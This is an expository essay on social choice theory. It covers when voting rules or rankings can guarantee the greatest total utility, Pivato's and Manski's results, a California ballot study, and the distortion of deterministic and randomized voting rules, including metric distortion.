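Sometimes several people's gains can be combined to match one larger loss. Suppose Ann's gain is at least as large as going from severe pain to mild pain, and Bob's is at least as large as going from mild pain to none. Together they gain at least as much as someone who goes from severe pain to none. If Carol's loss is no larger than this, Ann and Bob's combined gain is at least as large as her loss, even if neither of them alone gains as much as she loses.

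### When different ways of comparing gains agree

Pivato (2011) examines how far such reasoning can go. The paper starts with a set of possible personal states, each of which includes everything about a person's body, mind and circumstances that affects their welfare. For some pairs of changes from one state to another, one change can be ranked as at least as great an improvement as the other. Many other pairs may be incomparable. The rankings must satisfy a few consistency conditions. For example, if one change is better than another, then undoing the first must be worse than undoing the second.

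A social change consists of one change of state for each person. Pivato considers rankings of social changes that satisfy the same consistency conditions and two further axioms. The Pareto axiom requires one social change to be at least as good as another if it is at least as great an improvement for every person. Anonymity requires that exchanging people's complete states, including their personalities, makes no difference. Three rankings are of particular interest:

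- The **minimal ordering** ranks one social change above another only when every ranking that satisfies the axioms does so.
- The **net-gain ordering** divides people into groups and combines their gains in chains, as with Ann and Bob, to show that one change brings a larger total gain than another.
- The **approximate-utilitarian ordering** ranks one change at least as high as another when its total gain in utility is at least as great for every utility function that fits the known comparisons.

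The approximate-utilitarian ordering is close to being "guaranteed better", but it also allows ties. Here a single utility function covers everyone, because each person's state already includes how they differ from other people.

Pivato proves that the net-gain and minimal orderings are the same if the comparisons are "empathic", meaning that for any change of state and any starting point, some change from that starting point is exactly as large. The result requires neither a finite population nor a utility function that fits the comparisons.

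For the approximate-utilitarian ordering to coincide with the other two, the comparisons must also have a multiutility representation. This is a set of utility functions such that one change is at least as good as another exactly when it increases utility at least as much under every function in the set. Either the population or the set of functions must also be finite. When these conditions hold, anyone who accepts the axioms must accept every ranking that all compatible utility functions support, and each of these rankings can be justified by combining and comparing people's gains.

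For example, suppose several numbers describe each person's well-being, such as measures of health and education, and each can take any value. One change is at least as good as another only if it raises every measure by at least as much. All three orderings then compare the population's total on each measure separately. They rank a policy that adds 10 to total health and 4 to total education above one that adds 8 and 3. But none of them ranks it above or below one that adds 8 and 6, because the evidence doesn't determine how much education is worth a unit of health.

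A related theorem applies to social rankings that can be represented by a set of social welfare functions, each of which assigns a number to every state of society. If the population is finite, these are exactly the rankings that compare sums of utilities for some set of compatible utility functions. This set need not include all the compatible functions. Somebody might leave out functions because they reflect information that seems ethically irrelevant, and could then rank more changes.

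The empathy condition fails on any scale with a highest and a lowest point. On the unit-range scale, for example, somebody at 0.9 cannot gain another 0.5. Pivato calls the condition "somewhat restrictive" and leaves open whether a weaker one would be enough. Without the empathy condition, whatever the net-gain method establishes still holds in every ranking that satisfies the axioms, but the axioms may imply some conclusions that the method does not establish.

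Prioritarians would reject the Pareto axiom as Pivato uses it. Ordinary Pareto dominance compares two outcomes for the same people, but Pivato's axiom also compares changes from different starting points, so a gain of 5 to a rich person counts for at least as much as a gain of 4 to a poor one. Because the axioms already exclude giving priority to the worse-off, the theorems cannot be used to argue against doing so.

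### Voters who share an unknown scale

Rankings alone can establish a guaranteed winner if every voter's utilities follow the same pattern. Suppose every voter's first choice has utility s₁, their second s₂, and so on down to sₘ for their last. The observer knows only that these numbers decrease from first place to last. This assumption is stronger than a unit-range scale, which allows voters to differ in how much they value their second choices.

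Let Nₖ(x) be the number of voters who rank x among their top k alternatives, and let gₖ = sₖ − sₖ₊₁ be the gap in utility between neighbouring places. A voter who ranks x in place r gets utility sₘ plus all the gaps from place r down to the last place. The gap gₖ therefore counts once for every voter who has x in their top k. Adding over all n voters gives

W(x) = nsₘ + N₁(x)g₁ + N₂(x)g₂ + … + Nₘ₋₁(x)gₘ₋₁.

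Subtracting the same expression for y leaves

W(x) − W(y) = [N₁(x) − N₁(y)]g₁ + … + [Nₘ₋₁(x) − Nₘ₋₁(y)]gₘ₋₁.

All the gaps are positive, so x is guaranteed better than y if, for every k, at least as many voters have x in their top k as have y there, with strictly more for some k. The condition is also necessary. If more voters have y than x in their top k for some k, a large enough gₖ gives y the greater sum, and if the counts are equal for every k, the sums always tie.

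In the ten-voter example, the counts are as follows.

| Alternative | Voters who rank it first | Voters who rank it first or second | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| y | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| z | 1 | 5 | 10 |

So W(x) − W(y) = 7g₁ + 5g₂, which is positive for any gaps. W(x) − W(z) is also positive for any gaps, so x is a guaranteed winner. This also follows from the Suppes–Sen principle, because a shared scale lets the observer rank utility levels across voters. Everyone who gets their first choice is equally well off, and better off than anyone who gets their second.

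A shared scale can provide guarantees that the unit-range scale does not. In Brams and Sanver's example with seven voters, three rank a, b, c, two rank b, c, a, one ranks b, a, c and one ranks c, a, b. The counts are 3, 5 and 7 for a, 3, 6 and 7 for b, and 1, 3 and 7 for c, so b is a guaranteed winner if the voters share a scale. On the unit-range scale, as shown earlier, a could have a greater sum than b.

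Even a shared scale may not settle whether a divisive alternative or a compromise has the greater total utility. Suppose five of ten voters rank x first and the other five rank it last, while four rank y first, four rank it second and two rank it last. Then W(x) − W(y) = g₁ − 3g₂, so x has the greater total only if the gap between first and second place, g₁, is more than three times the gap between second and third, g₂.

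The shared scale is a strong assumption because it excludes voters who barely care about the result. If voters' scales vary at random around a common one, the counts can still indicate which alternative is probably best, as in Pivato's statistical work on voting, but they no longer guarantee that it is best.

Combining the shared scale with Sen's uncertain weights weakens the assumption while keeping a guarantee. Suppose all ten voters have the same utility gaps, g₁ between first and second place and g₂ between second and third, except that each voter's gaps are multiplied by an unknown weight between 1 and k. Against either rival, x's supporters gain at least 8g₁ + 5g₂ in total, while the dissenter loses at most kg₁. If k is 8 or less, x is a guaranteed winner whatever the gaps are. If k is greater than 8, a rival could have the greater sum, but only if g₂ is small enough relative to g₁.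 When the two gaps are equal, x remains a guaranteed winner for any k below 13, as before.

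## When the winner of a vote probably has the greatest sum

An observer often knows how people voted but nothing about their weights, scales or utility gaps. Suppose a share s of voters prefer a proposal to the status quo, and all utilities lie between 0 and 1. Each supporter gains at most 1, each opponent loses at most 1, and anyone's gain or loss may be close to 0. The average gain from adopting the proposal can therefore lie anywhere between −(1 − s) and s. With 99% in favour, the range is −0.01 to 0.99. The lower end is negative whenever anyone is opposed, so without further bounds on gains and losses, only a unanimous vote guarantees that the proposal has the greater sum.

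Calling the proposal probably better requires either more evidence or an assumption about the distribution of utilities.

### What the vote and the status quo reveal

A vote can reveal one policy's exact average utility but nothing about the other's. In an example from Manski, the proposal gives each person a utility of either 0 or 1, while the status quo gives everyone something in between. People vote for the proposal exactly when it would give them 1, so if 70% vote for it, its average utility is 0.7. The status quo's average could still be 0.1 or 0.9.

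People already live under the status quo, so its welfare is easier to observe than the proposal's. Manski's bounds, illustrated earlier for people who all had a utility of 0.4, also work when present utilities differ. Under the proposal, each supporter's utility may rise as high as 1, and each opponent's may fall as low as 0. Suppose 70% vote for the proposal, and that supporters now have an average utility of 0.3 and opponents 0.8. The status quo's average is then 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.45. The proposal's average lies between 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94. As before, the status quo's average falls inside the interval.

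A planner who has to decide anyway could assume that each person's utility under the proposal is in the middle of its possible range. If person i now has utility aᵢ, a supporter gains (1 − aᵢ)/2 and an opponent loses aᵢ/2. Averaged over the population, the net gain is

(s − ā)/2,

where ā is the status quo's average utility. On this assumption the proposal is better exactly when its share of the vote exceeds ā. In the example 0.7 is greater than 0.45, so the planner adopts it. If ā were 0.8, the planner would keep the status quo despite the 70% majority, because people who are already well off have little to gain and a lot to lose.

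Manski shows that the same threshold minimises maximum regret, so a planner can use it without assigning probabilities. A planner who considers only the lowest possible welfare would never adopt the proposal, however people voted. Manski knows of no existing voting procedure whose threshold rises with the welfare of the status quo, and thinks the idea deserves serious consideration.

One difficulty is that the threshold depends on where the scale ends. If the best possible utility were 2 instead of 1, in the same units, the same status quo would be less than a quarter of the way up the scale, and the proposal would need only 22.5% of the vote. The rule therefore requires knowing the best and worst utilities anyone could have, which is not normally necessary for comparing two sums.

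### When the majority's favourite has the greatest sum

A majority vote between two alternatives picks the one with the greater sum of utilities when the voters' mean and median gains from having one instead of the other have the same sign. Pivato calls a utility profile "reasonable" if this condition holds for every pair of alternatives. He proves that a reasonable profile always has a Condorcet winner, an alternative that beats every rival in a head-to-head majority vote, and that this alternative has the greatest sum. The proof is that the alternative with the greatest sum has a positive mean gain over any rival, so its median gain is also positive and a majority prefers it.

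A mean and a median never differ by more than one standard deviation. If voters gain 2 units on average from x rather than y, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the median gain must be at least 0.5, so a majority prefers x. This reasoning works only when the average gain or loss is larger than the standard deviation, and in many close decisions it is not. In the first example, with gains of 1, 1 and −7, the mean is about −1.7 and the standard deviation is about 3.8.

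Pivato argues that large populations will still often be reasonable. Suppose each voter's utility function is drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Suppose also that this distribution has a finite variance and that, for every pair of alternatives, its mean and median gains have the same sign. Any normal distribution meets these conditions if no two alternatives have the same mean utility. In a large electorate, the voters' actual mean and median gains will probably be close to the distribution's, and so will probably have the same sign as each other.

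For m alternatives and a large enough number of voters n, the probability that the profile is not reasonable is less than

(m²/2)(2√n qⁿ + C/n).

The term with q, a number below 1, limits the chance that some majority among the actual voters goes against the distribution's median. If the distribution splits voters 60–40 on the most evenly divided pair, q is about 0.98. The term with C limits the chance that the actual voters' mean gain on some pair has the wrong sign. C is the largest value, over all pairs, of the variance of the gain divided by the square of its mean. Pivato's example has seven alternatives and 10,000 voters, with q equal to 0.98 and C equal to 10. The q term is then negligible, and the bound is about 2.5%. With 100,000 voters it would be about 0.25%.

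The bound is much weaker when two alternatives are nearly tied. If the mean gain is a hundredth of the standard deviation, C is 10,000, and with 10,000 voters the bound exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out. If the mean gain is exactly 0, adding voters never makes agreement certain. With normally distributed gains, the number of votes for x and the sum of the gains have a correlation of about 0.8, and in any large electorate the winner of the vote has the greater total utility only about 79% of the time. But Pivato notes that these mistakes lose little utility per voter, because the two alternatives' average utilities are nearly equal.

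He obtains a similar result for spatial models, in which policies are points whose coordinates might be tax rates or spending levels. Each voter has an ideal point, and their utility falls at an increasing rate as policy moves away from it. If the ideal points are independent draws from a distribution that looks the same in every direction from its centre, then in a large electorate the alternative closest to the centre is very likely to be both the Condorcet winner and the one with the greatest total utility.

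This can fail without symmetry. Suppose 60% of voters want a spending level of 0, 40% want 10, and everyone's loss is the square of the distance from their ideal. A majority prefers 0 to 4, but the average loss is 0.4 × 100 = 40 at a level of 0 and 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 36 = 24 at a level of 4. If each loss were equal to the distance instead, people would vote the same way, but 0 would be better, with an average loss of 4 against 4.8.

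### Borda, approval and evaluative voting

Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, proves similar results for voting rules that add up points. His model for rankings allows voters to rank the alternatives in any way. Each voter's utilities are independent draws from a single distribution, sorted to match that voter's ranking and multiplied by an unknown weight. The weights are independent and average 1, but they can vary widely, so some voters can have much more at stake than others. For each voter who ranks an alternative k-th, that alternative should receive points equal to the average value of the k-th highest draw. In a large electorate, the alternative with the most points very probably has a total utility close to the greatest, because individual departures from these averages mostly cancel out.

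In the ten-voter example, suppose all the weights are 1 and the draws are uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of three draws averages 3/4, the middle one 1/2 and the lowest 1/4, so the expected sums are 7 for x and 4 each for y and z. The lead of x over either rival averages 3 with a standard deviation of about 0.65, so a lead of zero or less would be more than four standard deviations below the mean. Under this model x almost certainly has the greatest sum, although the rankings alone don't guarantee it.

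The correct points depend on the distribution. With three alternatives and any symmetric distribution, the points for second place are exactly halfway between those for first and last, so the Borda count is the right rule. In 2011, Jose Apesteguia and colleagues had conjectured from simulations that the Borda count was the best points rule for three alternatives in large populations. With more alternatives, the Borda count may be slightly wrong even under a symmetric distribution. The table compares it with the correct points for seven alternatives and normally distributed utilities, both rescaled to run from 100 to 0.

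| Place | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct points | 100 | 78 | 63 | 50 | 37 | 22 | 0 |
| Borda count | 100 | 83 | 67 | 50 | 33 | 17 | 0 |

A skewed distribution makes more difference. If utilities follow an exponential distribution, in which high values are rare, second place out of three is worth only a third as much as first. You can't infer the true distribution from the rankings, and Pivato says it has to be determined empirically.

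Approval voting suits voters who sort alternatives into good and bad with little in between. Pivato supposes that each voter approves of some set of alternatives, and that their utilities for these are draws from one distribution, with average g, while their utilities for the rest are draws from another, with a lower average b. If A(x) voters approve of x, and the weights again average 1, the expected value of W(x) is

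nb + (g − b)A(x).

An alternative with more approvals therefore has a greater expected sum, and in a large electorate the actual sum per voter will probably be close to its expected value. Voters may approve of different numbers of alternatives, which the model for rankings cannot represent well.

Evaluative voting, in which voters score every alternative from 0 to 1, needs the fewest assumptions. Suppose each voter honestly reports their utilities on the unit-range scale, and their true utilities are these scores times an unknown weight. Suppose also that the weights are independent, with mean 1 and variance at most σ². Pivato proves that the winner's average utility is then very probably within any chosen distance δ of the highest average utility available.

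The speed of convergence follows from a simple argument. For any one alternative, the difference between its average true utility and its average score has a variance of at most σ²/n. The winner can fall short by more than δ only if this difference is at least δ/2 for some alternative. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, the chance of this is at most 4σ²/(nδ²) for each alternative. To keep the total chance of failure below p with m alternatives, it is enough to have

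n > 4mσ²/(pδ²).

Pivato's 2013 formula is 8σ²/(pδ²) for any number of alternatives, but this argument supports it only for two. With three alternatives, σ² = 1, and both p and δ equal to 0.05, 96,000 voters are enough. Halving p doubles this number, and halving δ quadruples it. The bounds for points rules and approval voting shrink at the same rate, with constants that depend on the distributions.

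Voters can also make mistakes about their own utilities. In one of Pivato's examples, utilities lie on a scale 18 units long and voters' errors have a variance of 5. With two alternatives, 600,000 voters are enough for a 99% chance that the winner's average utility is within 0.2 units of the best. Dishonest scores are a harder problem because they don't cancel out. In a large electorate, a strategic voter does best to give every alternative either 0 or 1, which turns evaluative voting into approval voting.

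### When more voters make the wrong answer more certain

All these results for points, approvals and scores require that a voter's weight be unrelated to what the voter wants. For rankings, Pivato states explicitly that voters with some preference orders must not have systematically stronger preferences than voters with others. Public decisions often break this condition. A new road, for example, may save most residents a few minutes a day but force a few to move.

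Suppose each resident independently has a 90% chance of gaining 1 unit from the road and a 10% chance of losing 20. The median gain is 1, but the mean is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. The road lowers total utility whenever more than 1 in 21 residents lose from it. Usually about 1 in 10 do, so a majority will probably approve a road that lowers total utility.

| Number of residents | Chance that a majority wants the road and it lowers the sum |
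|---|---|
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9999% |

In a small group there is a fair chance that nobody loses and the majority is right. As the group grows, the shares of winners and losers settle near 90% and 10%, and the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong. Pivato's theorem does not apply because the distribution's mean and median have opposite signs. Evaluative voting would not help either, because with only two options, adding up unit-range scores is the same as counting votes.

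The vote would be the same in a town where the losers lose only 1 unit each. Manski therefore objects to Pivato's description of reasonableness as a mild assumption. Pivato himself says that whether a particular society satisfies it is an empirical question. He suggests surveying the utilities of a representative sample, for instance through willingness to pay, and then holding a vote if the profile turns out to be reasonable. But a survey good enough to establish the sign of every mean gain already shows which alternative has the greatest sum, so the vote mainly adds protection against people who exaggerate in surveys.

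The independence of voters is also doubtful. Pivato cites evidence against it and notes that members of the same community may have similar preferences. His results still hold if correlations are weak, but strong correlations reduce the effective number of voters. If 10,000 voters belonged to 100 communities whose members had identical utilities, they would provide only as much information as 100 independent voters. In Pivato's example with seven alternatives, the bound of 2.5% would then rise above 100% and become useless.

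Voters may also differ in ways that an observer could predict. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, study rules that treat all voters alike and give them no reason to lie. They prove that, among these rules, the threshold that Grüner and colleagues calculate from average gains and losses gives the greatest expected sum when all voters' gains and losses come from the same distribution. In their example where some voters predictably have more at stake, two members of a group of three almost always either gain 10 from a reform or lose 100, with equal probability, while the third almost always gains or loses 1.

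If the vote is two to one in favour, there is almost a two-thirds chance that the dissenter would lose 100, and adopting the reform lowers the sum by about 53 on average. The best rule that only counts votes therefore requires unanimity, and its expected sum is about 2.6. Azrieli and colleagues construct a rule that also uses reported intensities and raises this to about 5 without rewarding exaggeration. It adopts the reform when the two members with high stakes each gain 10 and the third loses 1. Designing such a rule requires precise knowledge of the distributions, which few real groups have.

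### Evidence from four California propositions

Researchers can't easily study how often real majorities choose the side with the greater total utility, because they need a measure of utility as well as the votes. Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, recruited 647 Californians online in May 2016 and asked how they would vote on four propositions then being prepared for the state ballot. The propositions concerned bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants, teachers' tenure, and public votes on large infrastructure bonds. Participants then divided 100 points among the propositions by how important each was to them. Casella and Sanchez treated the side with more total points as the one with the greater total utility.

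Two randomly assigned samples of 306 and 313 people remained after incomplete or careless responses were excluded. The majority side also had more points in seven of the eight votes. The exception was the immigration proposition in the first sample, which failed by 129 votes to 125 even though the side in favor had more points.

To see how often this might happen in similar electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 new electorates at random from each sample, allowing the same person to appear more than once. They measured success on a scale where 0% is the average result of tossing a coin for each proposition and 100% is the result of always choosing the side with more points. Majority voting averaged 71% in one set of simulations and 94% in the other. The difference came largely from chance variation on the immigration proposition, where opinion was almost evenly divided. With the two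 samples combined, majority voting achieved 89%.

These figures probably make majority voting look better than it is in one respect. Everyone had the same 100 points, so a person whose life depended on the immigration proposition could give it no more points than someone with a mild interest in it and none in the other three. Undocumented immigrants, who had the most at stake, could not have voted on it at all. On the other hand, the test was hard for majority voting because the researchers had chosen propositions that were unlikely to produce landslides.

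The study also tested two ways of letting voters express intensity. Under storable votes, each person had one extra vote to use on any proposition. Under a simplified form of quadratic voting, people could concentrate their votes on fewer propositions, but doing so reduced their total voting power. In the combined sample these systems achieved 94% and 97%, although the differences from majority voting were not statistically significant. In about one in seven of the simulated electorates where a minority won at least one proposition, total utility was lower than it would have been under majority voting.

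## How much welfare can be lost when there is no guaranteed winner

A group with no guaranteed winner and no probabilities it trusts can still find out how bad its choice could be. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of this, called distortion, in 2006. It uses the ratio, in each compatible profile, of the greatest social welfare of any alternative to the social welfare of the chosen alternative. The distortion of the choice is the largest value of this ratio over all compatible profiles, or the least upper bound if there is no largest value.

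If x has a distortion of 2, some other alternative might have twice the total utility of x, but none can have more than twice. Distortion can't be less than 1. If it is exactly 1, x has at least as much total utility as every other alternative in every compatible profile, so x is certain to be among the best.

In the ten-voter example on the unit-sum scale, x is not a guaranteed winner, and the following utilities are the worst case for it.

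| Number of voters | Ranking | Utility of x | Utility of y | Utility of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | x, z, y | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | x, y, z | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | y, x, z | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | z, x, y | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum over all ten | | 8/3 | 11/3 | 11/3 |

The distortion of x is therefore 11/8, or 1.375, so x always provides at least 8/11 (about 73%) of the greatest total utility. The eight voters who rank x first can't give it less than 1/3 each, and the other two give it nothing. Strict rankings don't allow the ties in the table, but they allow utilities as close to these as we like.

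Choosing y would be far riskier. If x's eight supporters give all their utility to x and y's supporter is indifferent among the three alternatives, W(y) is 1/3. W(x) could then be as high as 8 + 1/3 + 1/2, which is 26.5 times W(y).

### Ratios and differences

Maximum regret measures the same kind of loss, but as a difference. In the table, the greatest sum exceeds W(x) by 11/3 − 8/3 = 1, which is also x's maximum regret.

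Distortion, which is a ratio, and regret, which is a difference, respond differently when utilities are multiplied or shifted. In the first example, the sums were 13 for x and 18 for y, so choosing x gave a distortion of about 1.38 and a regret of 5. Multiplying everyone's utilities by 10 raises the regret to 50 but leaves the distortion unchanged. Adding 100 to voter 1's utility for each alternative leaves the regret at 5 but lowers the distortion to 118/113, or about 1.04. Distortion therefore requires utilities to have a meaningful zero, while finding the alternative with the greatest sum does not.

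Which choice is safer can also depend on the measure. Suppose three voters rank four alternatives in the order a, b, c, d and three others rank them in the order d, b, c, a, with utilities again on the unit-sum scale.

| Choice | Worst case | Its sum | Greatest sum | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a's supporters are indifferent; d's supporters give everything to d | 0.75 | 3.75 | 5 | 3 |
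| b | Everyone gives everything to their favourite | 0 | 3 | unbounded | 3 |

The group could lose up to 3 units of welfare with either choice, but b's distortion is infinite because its total utility might be zero. A group that cares about how many units it could lose has no reason to treat b as riskier.

### The cost of choosing a single alternative

The distortion of a voting rule is the largest distortion of its choices over all possible sets of rankings. Anshelevich and colleagues give a short argument that, for rules that don't use chance, the lowest possible distortion on the unit-sum scale is of order m², where m is the number of alternatives.

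Under plurality voting, which chooses the alternative with the most first places, the greatest total utility of any alternative is at most m² times the winner's. At least n/m voters rank the winner first, and each of them gives it a utility of at least 1/m, because a voter's favourite has at least the average utility. The winner's total is therefore at least n/m², while no alternative can have a total above n.

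An example with ten alternatives shows why no other rule can do much better. Suppose there are 80 voters. Eight of the alternatives are each the first choice of ten voters, and the other two, b and c, are each the second choice of 40.

- If the rule chooses b or c, every voter might give all their utility to their favourite. The chosen alternative then has a sum of zero.
- If the rule chooses one of the eight favourites, its ten supporters might be indifferent between everything, which gives it a sum of only 1. Suppose these ten rank c second. The 40 voters who rank b second might each give it 1/2, and with 1/10 from each of the ten indifferent voters, W(b) is 21.

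So any rule that picks a single alternative has a distortion of at least 21 here. With m alternatives, the same construction gives a lower bound of m(m − 2)/4 + 1.

Without a common scale for voters' utilities, the distortion of a single alternative is unbounded unless every voter ranks it first. If even one voter prefers a rival, that voter's utility for the rival could be arbitrarily large, as in the rescaling lemma.

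### Why randomising helps

Suppose half of n voters prefer a to b and the other half prefer b to a. If the group chooses a, the worst case on the unit-sum scale is that a's supporters are indifferent and b's supporters get all their utility from b. Then W(a) is n/4 and W(b) is 3n/4, so the distortion is 3. Choosing b has the same worst case.

A coin toss has an expected total utility of n/2 whatever the utilities are, because each voter's two utilities add up to 1. Neither alternative can have a total above 3n/4, so the coin toss has a distortion of only 1.5. Tossing a coin helps because the profile that is worst for a is good for b. But the guarantee covers only the expected total, and the alternative the coin selects may still have a third of the other's total utility.

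With many alternatives, lotteries reduce the best possible distortion from order m² to order √m. To prove that it can't be of lower order, Boutilier and colleagues divide the voters into √m equal groups, each with a different favourite. With 100 alternatives and 1,000 voters, there are ten groups of 100. Any lottery must give at least one of the ten favourites a probability of 1/10 or less. Suppose that this favourite's supporters give it all their utility, while everyone else values every alternative at 1/100. Its total utility is then 109, and every other alternative's is 9. The lottery's expected total utility is at most 0.1 × 109 + 0.9 × 9 = 19, so its distortion is at least 109/19, or about 5.7.

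Boutilier and colleagues also designed a simple lottery that comes close to this limit. An alternative's harmonic score is the sum of 1/k points from each voter who ranks it k-th. With probability 1/2, the rule picks an alternative uniformly at random, and otherwise it picks one with probability proportional to its score. An alternative's total utility can't exceed its score, because a voter who ranks it k-th likes k − 1 others at least as much and has utilities that sum to 1, so the voter's utility for it is at most 1/k. If the best alternative has a high score, the rule is fairly likely to select it. If its score is low, its total utility must be low too, and a random pick does reasonably well by comparison. The distortion is at most 2√(m(ln m + 1)).

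In *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, Ebadian and colleagues removed the logarithm. Their rule randomly selects a committee of √m alternatives so that, for any alternative a, on average at most n/√m voters prefer a to every committee member. It then tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a random committee member or a random alternative from the full list.

The proof splits the voters into two groups. Those who prefer a to every committee member add at most 1 each to W(a), and together at most n/√m on average, which is √m times the expected sum from a random alternative (n/m). The other voters each like some committee member at least as much as a, so together they add at most the committee's combined sum, which is √m times the expected sum from a random committee member. Since the rule uses each method half the time, W(a) is at most 2√m times the rule's expected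 sum.

For 100 alternatives, this limits the distortion to 20, whereas a rule that doesn't use chance can't guarantee less than 2,451. Without a common scale, even a lottery can't guarantee a distortion below m, the number of alternatives, if every alternative is somebody's favourite. At least one alternative has a probability of 1/m or less, and its supporter might care far more than everyone else. Picking each alternative with equal probability guarantees a distortion of at most m, because the best alternative has a 1/m chance.

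### The best lottery for a given set of rankings

These bounds are for the worst possible rankings, but a group normally wants the best lottery for the rankings it has. Boutilier and colleagues showed in 2015 that linear programming can find this lottery. In *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, Ebadian and colleagues give a much smaller linear program.

A lottery p has a distortion of at most d exactly when

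W(a) − d × W(p) ≤ 0

for every alternative a and every compatible profile, where W(p) is the lottery's expected sum. The left-hand side is a sum over voters, so we can find each voter's greatest possible contribution separately. It occurs at a corner of the voter's unit-sum set, where their top r alternatives have utility 1/r each. If Pᵣ is the probability that the lottery selects one of those r alternatives, the contribution is

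- (1 − dPᵣ)/r if a is among the top r,
- −dPᵣ/r if it is not.

A linear program can't contain products of unknowns, and d and the probabilities are both unknown. Ebadian and colleagues therefore replace the product of d and each alternative's probability with a single unknown, q. The probabilities add up to 1, so the q's add up to d. The program minimizes this total while keeping the sum of the voters' greatest contributions at or below 0 for every a. Dividing each q by the total then gives the probabilities.

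In the ten-voter example, the solution is q = 1.1 for x and 0.1 each for y and z. The total is 1.3, so the best lottery gives x a probability of 11/13 and y and z 1/13 each. In the constraint for y, x's eight supporters and z's one supporter each contribute at most −0.1, and y's supporter contributes at most 0.9, so the sum is at most 0.

The lottery lowers the distortion from 1.375 to 1.3, but many groups would reasonably refuse it because it carries a 15% chance of selecting an alternative that nine of the ten voters like less than x.

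Ebadian and colleagues tested the program on 7,742 sets of real rankings. It took less than 10 seconds on average and under a minute in 99% of cases. The 2015 program averaged over three and a half minutes, even excluding the 20 cases it failed to finish in an hour.

They used other programs to calculate the distortion of various rules when there are few alternatives. Most of the lotteries in the table below choose each alternative with probability proportional to its points.

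| Method | 2 alternatives | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any lottery rule | 1.500 | 1.835 | 2.092 | 2.303 |
| Best lottery based on points | 1.500 | 1.870 | 2.188 | 2.474 |
| Lottery based on harmonic points | 1.556 | 1.987 | 2.354 | 2.682 |
| Lottery based on Borda points | 1.522 | 2.000 | 2.556 | 3.148 |
| Favourite of a random voter | 1.522 | 2.155 | 3.000 | 4.000 |
| Best points rule found that doesn't use chance | 3 | 5.5 | 8.333 | 11.418 |

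The first row gives lower limits found by computer search, so the best possible lottery rule may do slightly worse. The best lottery based on points comes close to those limits. For a group choosing among only a few alternatives, the figures are more useful than growth rates. For example, the golden rule lottery has the best growth rate of any lottery based on points, but the harmonic lottery does better with two to five alternatives.

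### When utility is distance

Much lower bounds are possible if voters and alternatives are points in a space and each voter's utility is the negative of their distance from the chosen alternative. The alternative with the greatest total utility is then the one with the lowest total distance from the voters. The distances can be literal, as when a town chooses a site for a library, or can represent differences of political opinion. The observer knows only how each voter ranks the alternatives by distance and that the distances obey the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Metric distortion is the largest possible ratio of the chosen alternative's total distance to the lowest total distance.

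The triangle inequality links voters' units. If x and y are a distance D apart, no voter can gain or lose more than D from having one instead of the other. Also, a voter who prefers x must be at least D/2 from y, since otherwise they would be closer to y. If a share s of the n voters prefer x, it follows that

cost(x) − cost(y) ≤ (1 − s)nD and cost(y) ≥ snD/2.

So cost(x) is at most (2/s − 1) times cost(y). If just over half of the voters prefer x to y, the ratio is at most 3. In the ten-voter example, nine voters prefer x to each rival, so x's total distance is at most 11/9 times any rival's, or about 22% more.

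No rule that picks a single alternative can guarantee that the total distance from voters to its choice is less than 3 times the smallest possible total. Suppose half of the n voters prefer a, the other half prefer b, and the rule chooses a. Let a and b be 1 unit apart, with b's supporters at b and a's supporters halfway between the two. The total distance is then n/2 + n/4 = 3n/4 for a and n/4 for b, a ratio of 3.

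Finding a rule that always achieves 3 took several years, because some elections have no alternative that wins every head-to-head vote. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah found one in 2020, and Kizilkaya and Kempe later found a simpler one called Plurality Veto. Each alternative starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. Voters then take turns removing a point from whichever remaining alternative they like least, and the last alternative with points wins.

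The proof pairs voters with each other. Suppose voter i removes a point that came from voter j's first place. The eventual winner w still has points at that stage, so i is at least as close to w as to j's favourite. For any alternative o, the distance from i to j's favourite is at most the length of the route through o and j. The last part of that route, from j to their favourite, is no longer than the distance from j to o. Hence

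d(i, w) ≤ d(i, o) + 2d(j, o).

Each voter removes one point and supplies one point. Adding over all the pairs therefore gives cost(w) ≤ 3 × cost(o).

Lotteries can achieve lower distortion. In the example with two equal groups, a coin toss gives an expected total distance of n/2, which is twice the minimum. Researchers conjectured that some lottery rule could guarantee a distortion of 2, but later work showed that none can guarantee less than about 2.1126. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule whose distortion is at most 2.1248, close to this limit. In 2024, the best known guarantee was still 2.753.

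Their rule comes from a game in which a defender draws several alternatives from a lottery and a challenger names one. A random voter then decides whether the challenger's alternative is better than all those drawn. The rule draws just one alternative from the defender's best lottery. Its distortion is at most 7/3 when the game uses two draws, and a refinement of the game lowers this bound to 2.1248. Cai and colleagues credit the main ideas of their analysis to OpenAI's models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

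Such lotteries may give many alternatives some chance of winning, including ones that most voters find unacceptable. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, prove that some lottery over just two alternatives always achieves a metric distortion below 3, although the improvement they guarantee is tiny. They note that no lottery over two alternatives can guarantee less than 7/3. If half the voters share a favourite, their method achieves exactly 7/3.

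Low metric distortion does not create guaranteed winners. Suppose one voter prefers y to x. That voter could be 1 unit from y and from everything they like better, and 3 units from all other alternatives, while everybody else is about 2 units from every alternative. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality, and y has a lower total distance than x. So, as with rankings alone, x is not a guaranteed winner if even one voter prefers another alternative to it.

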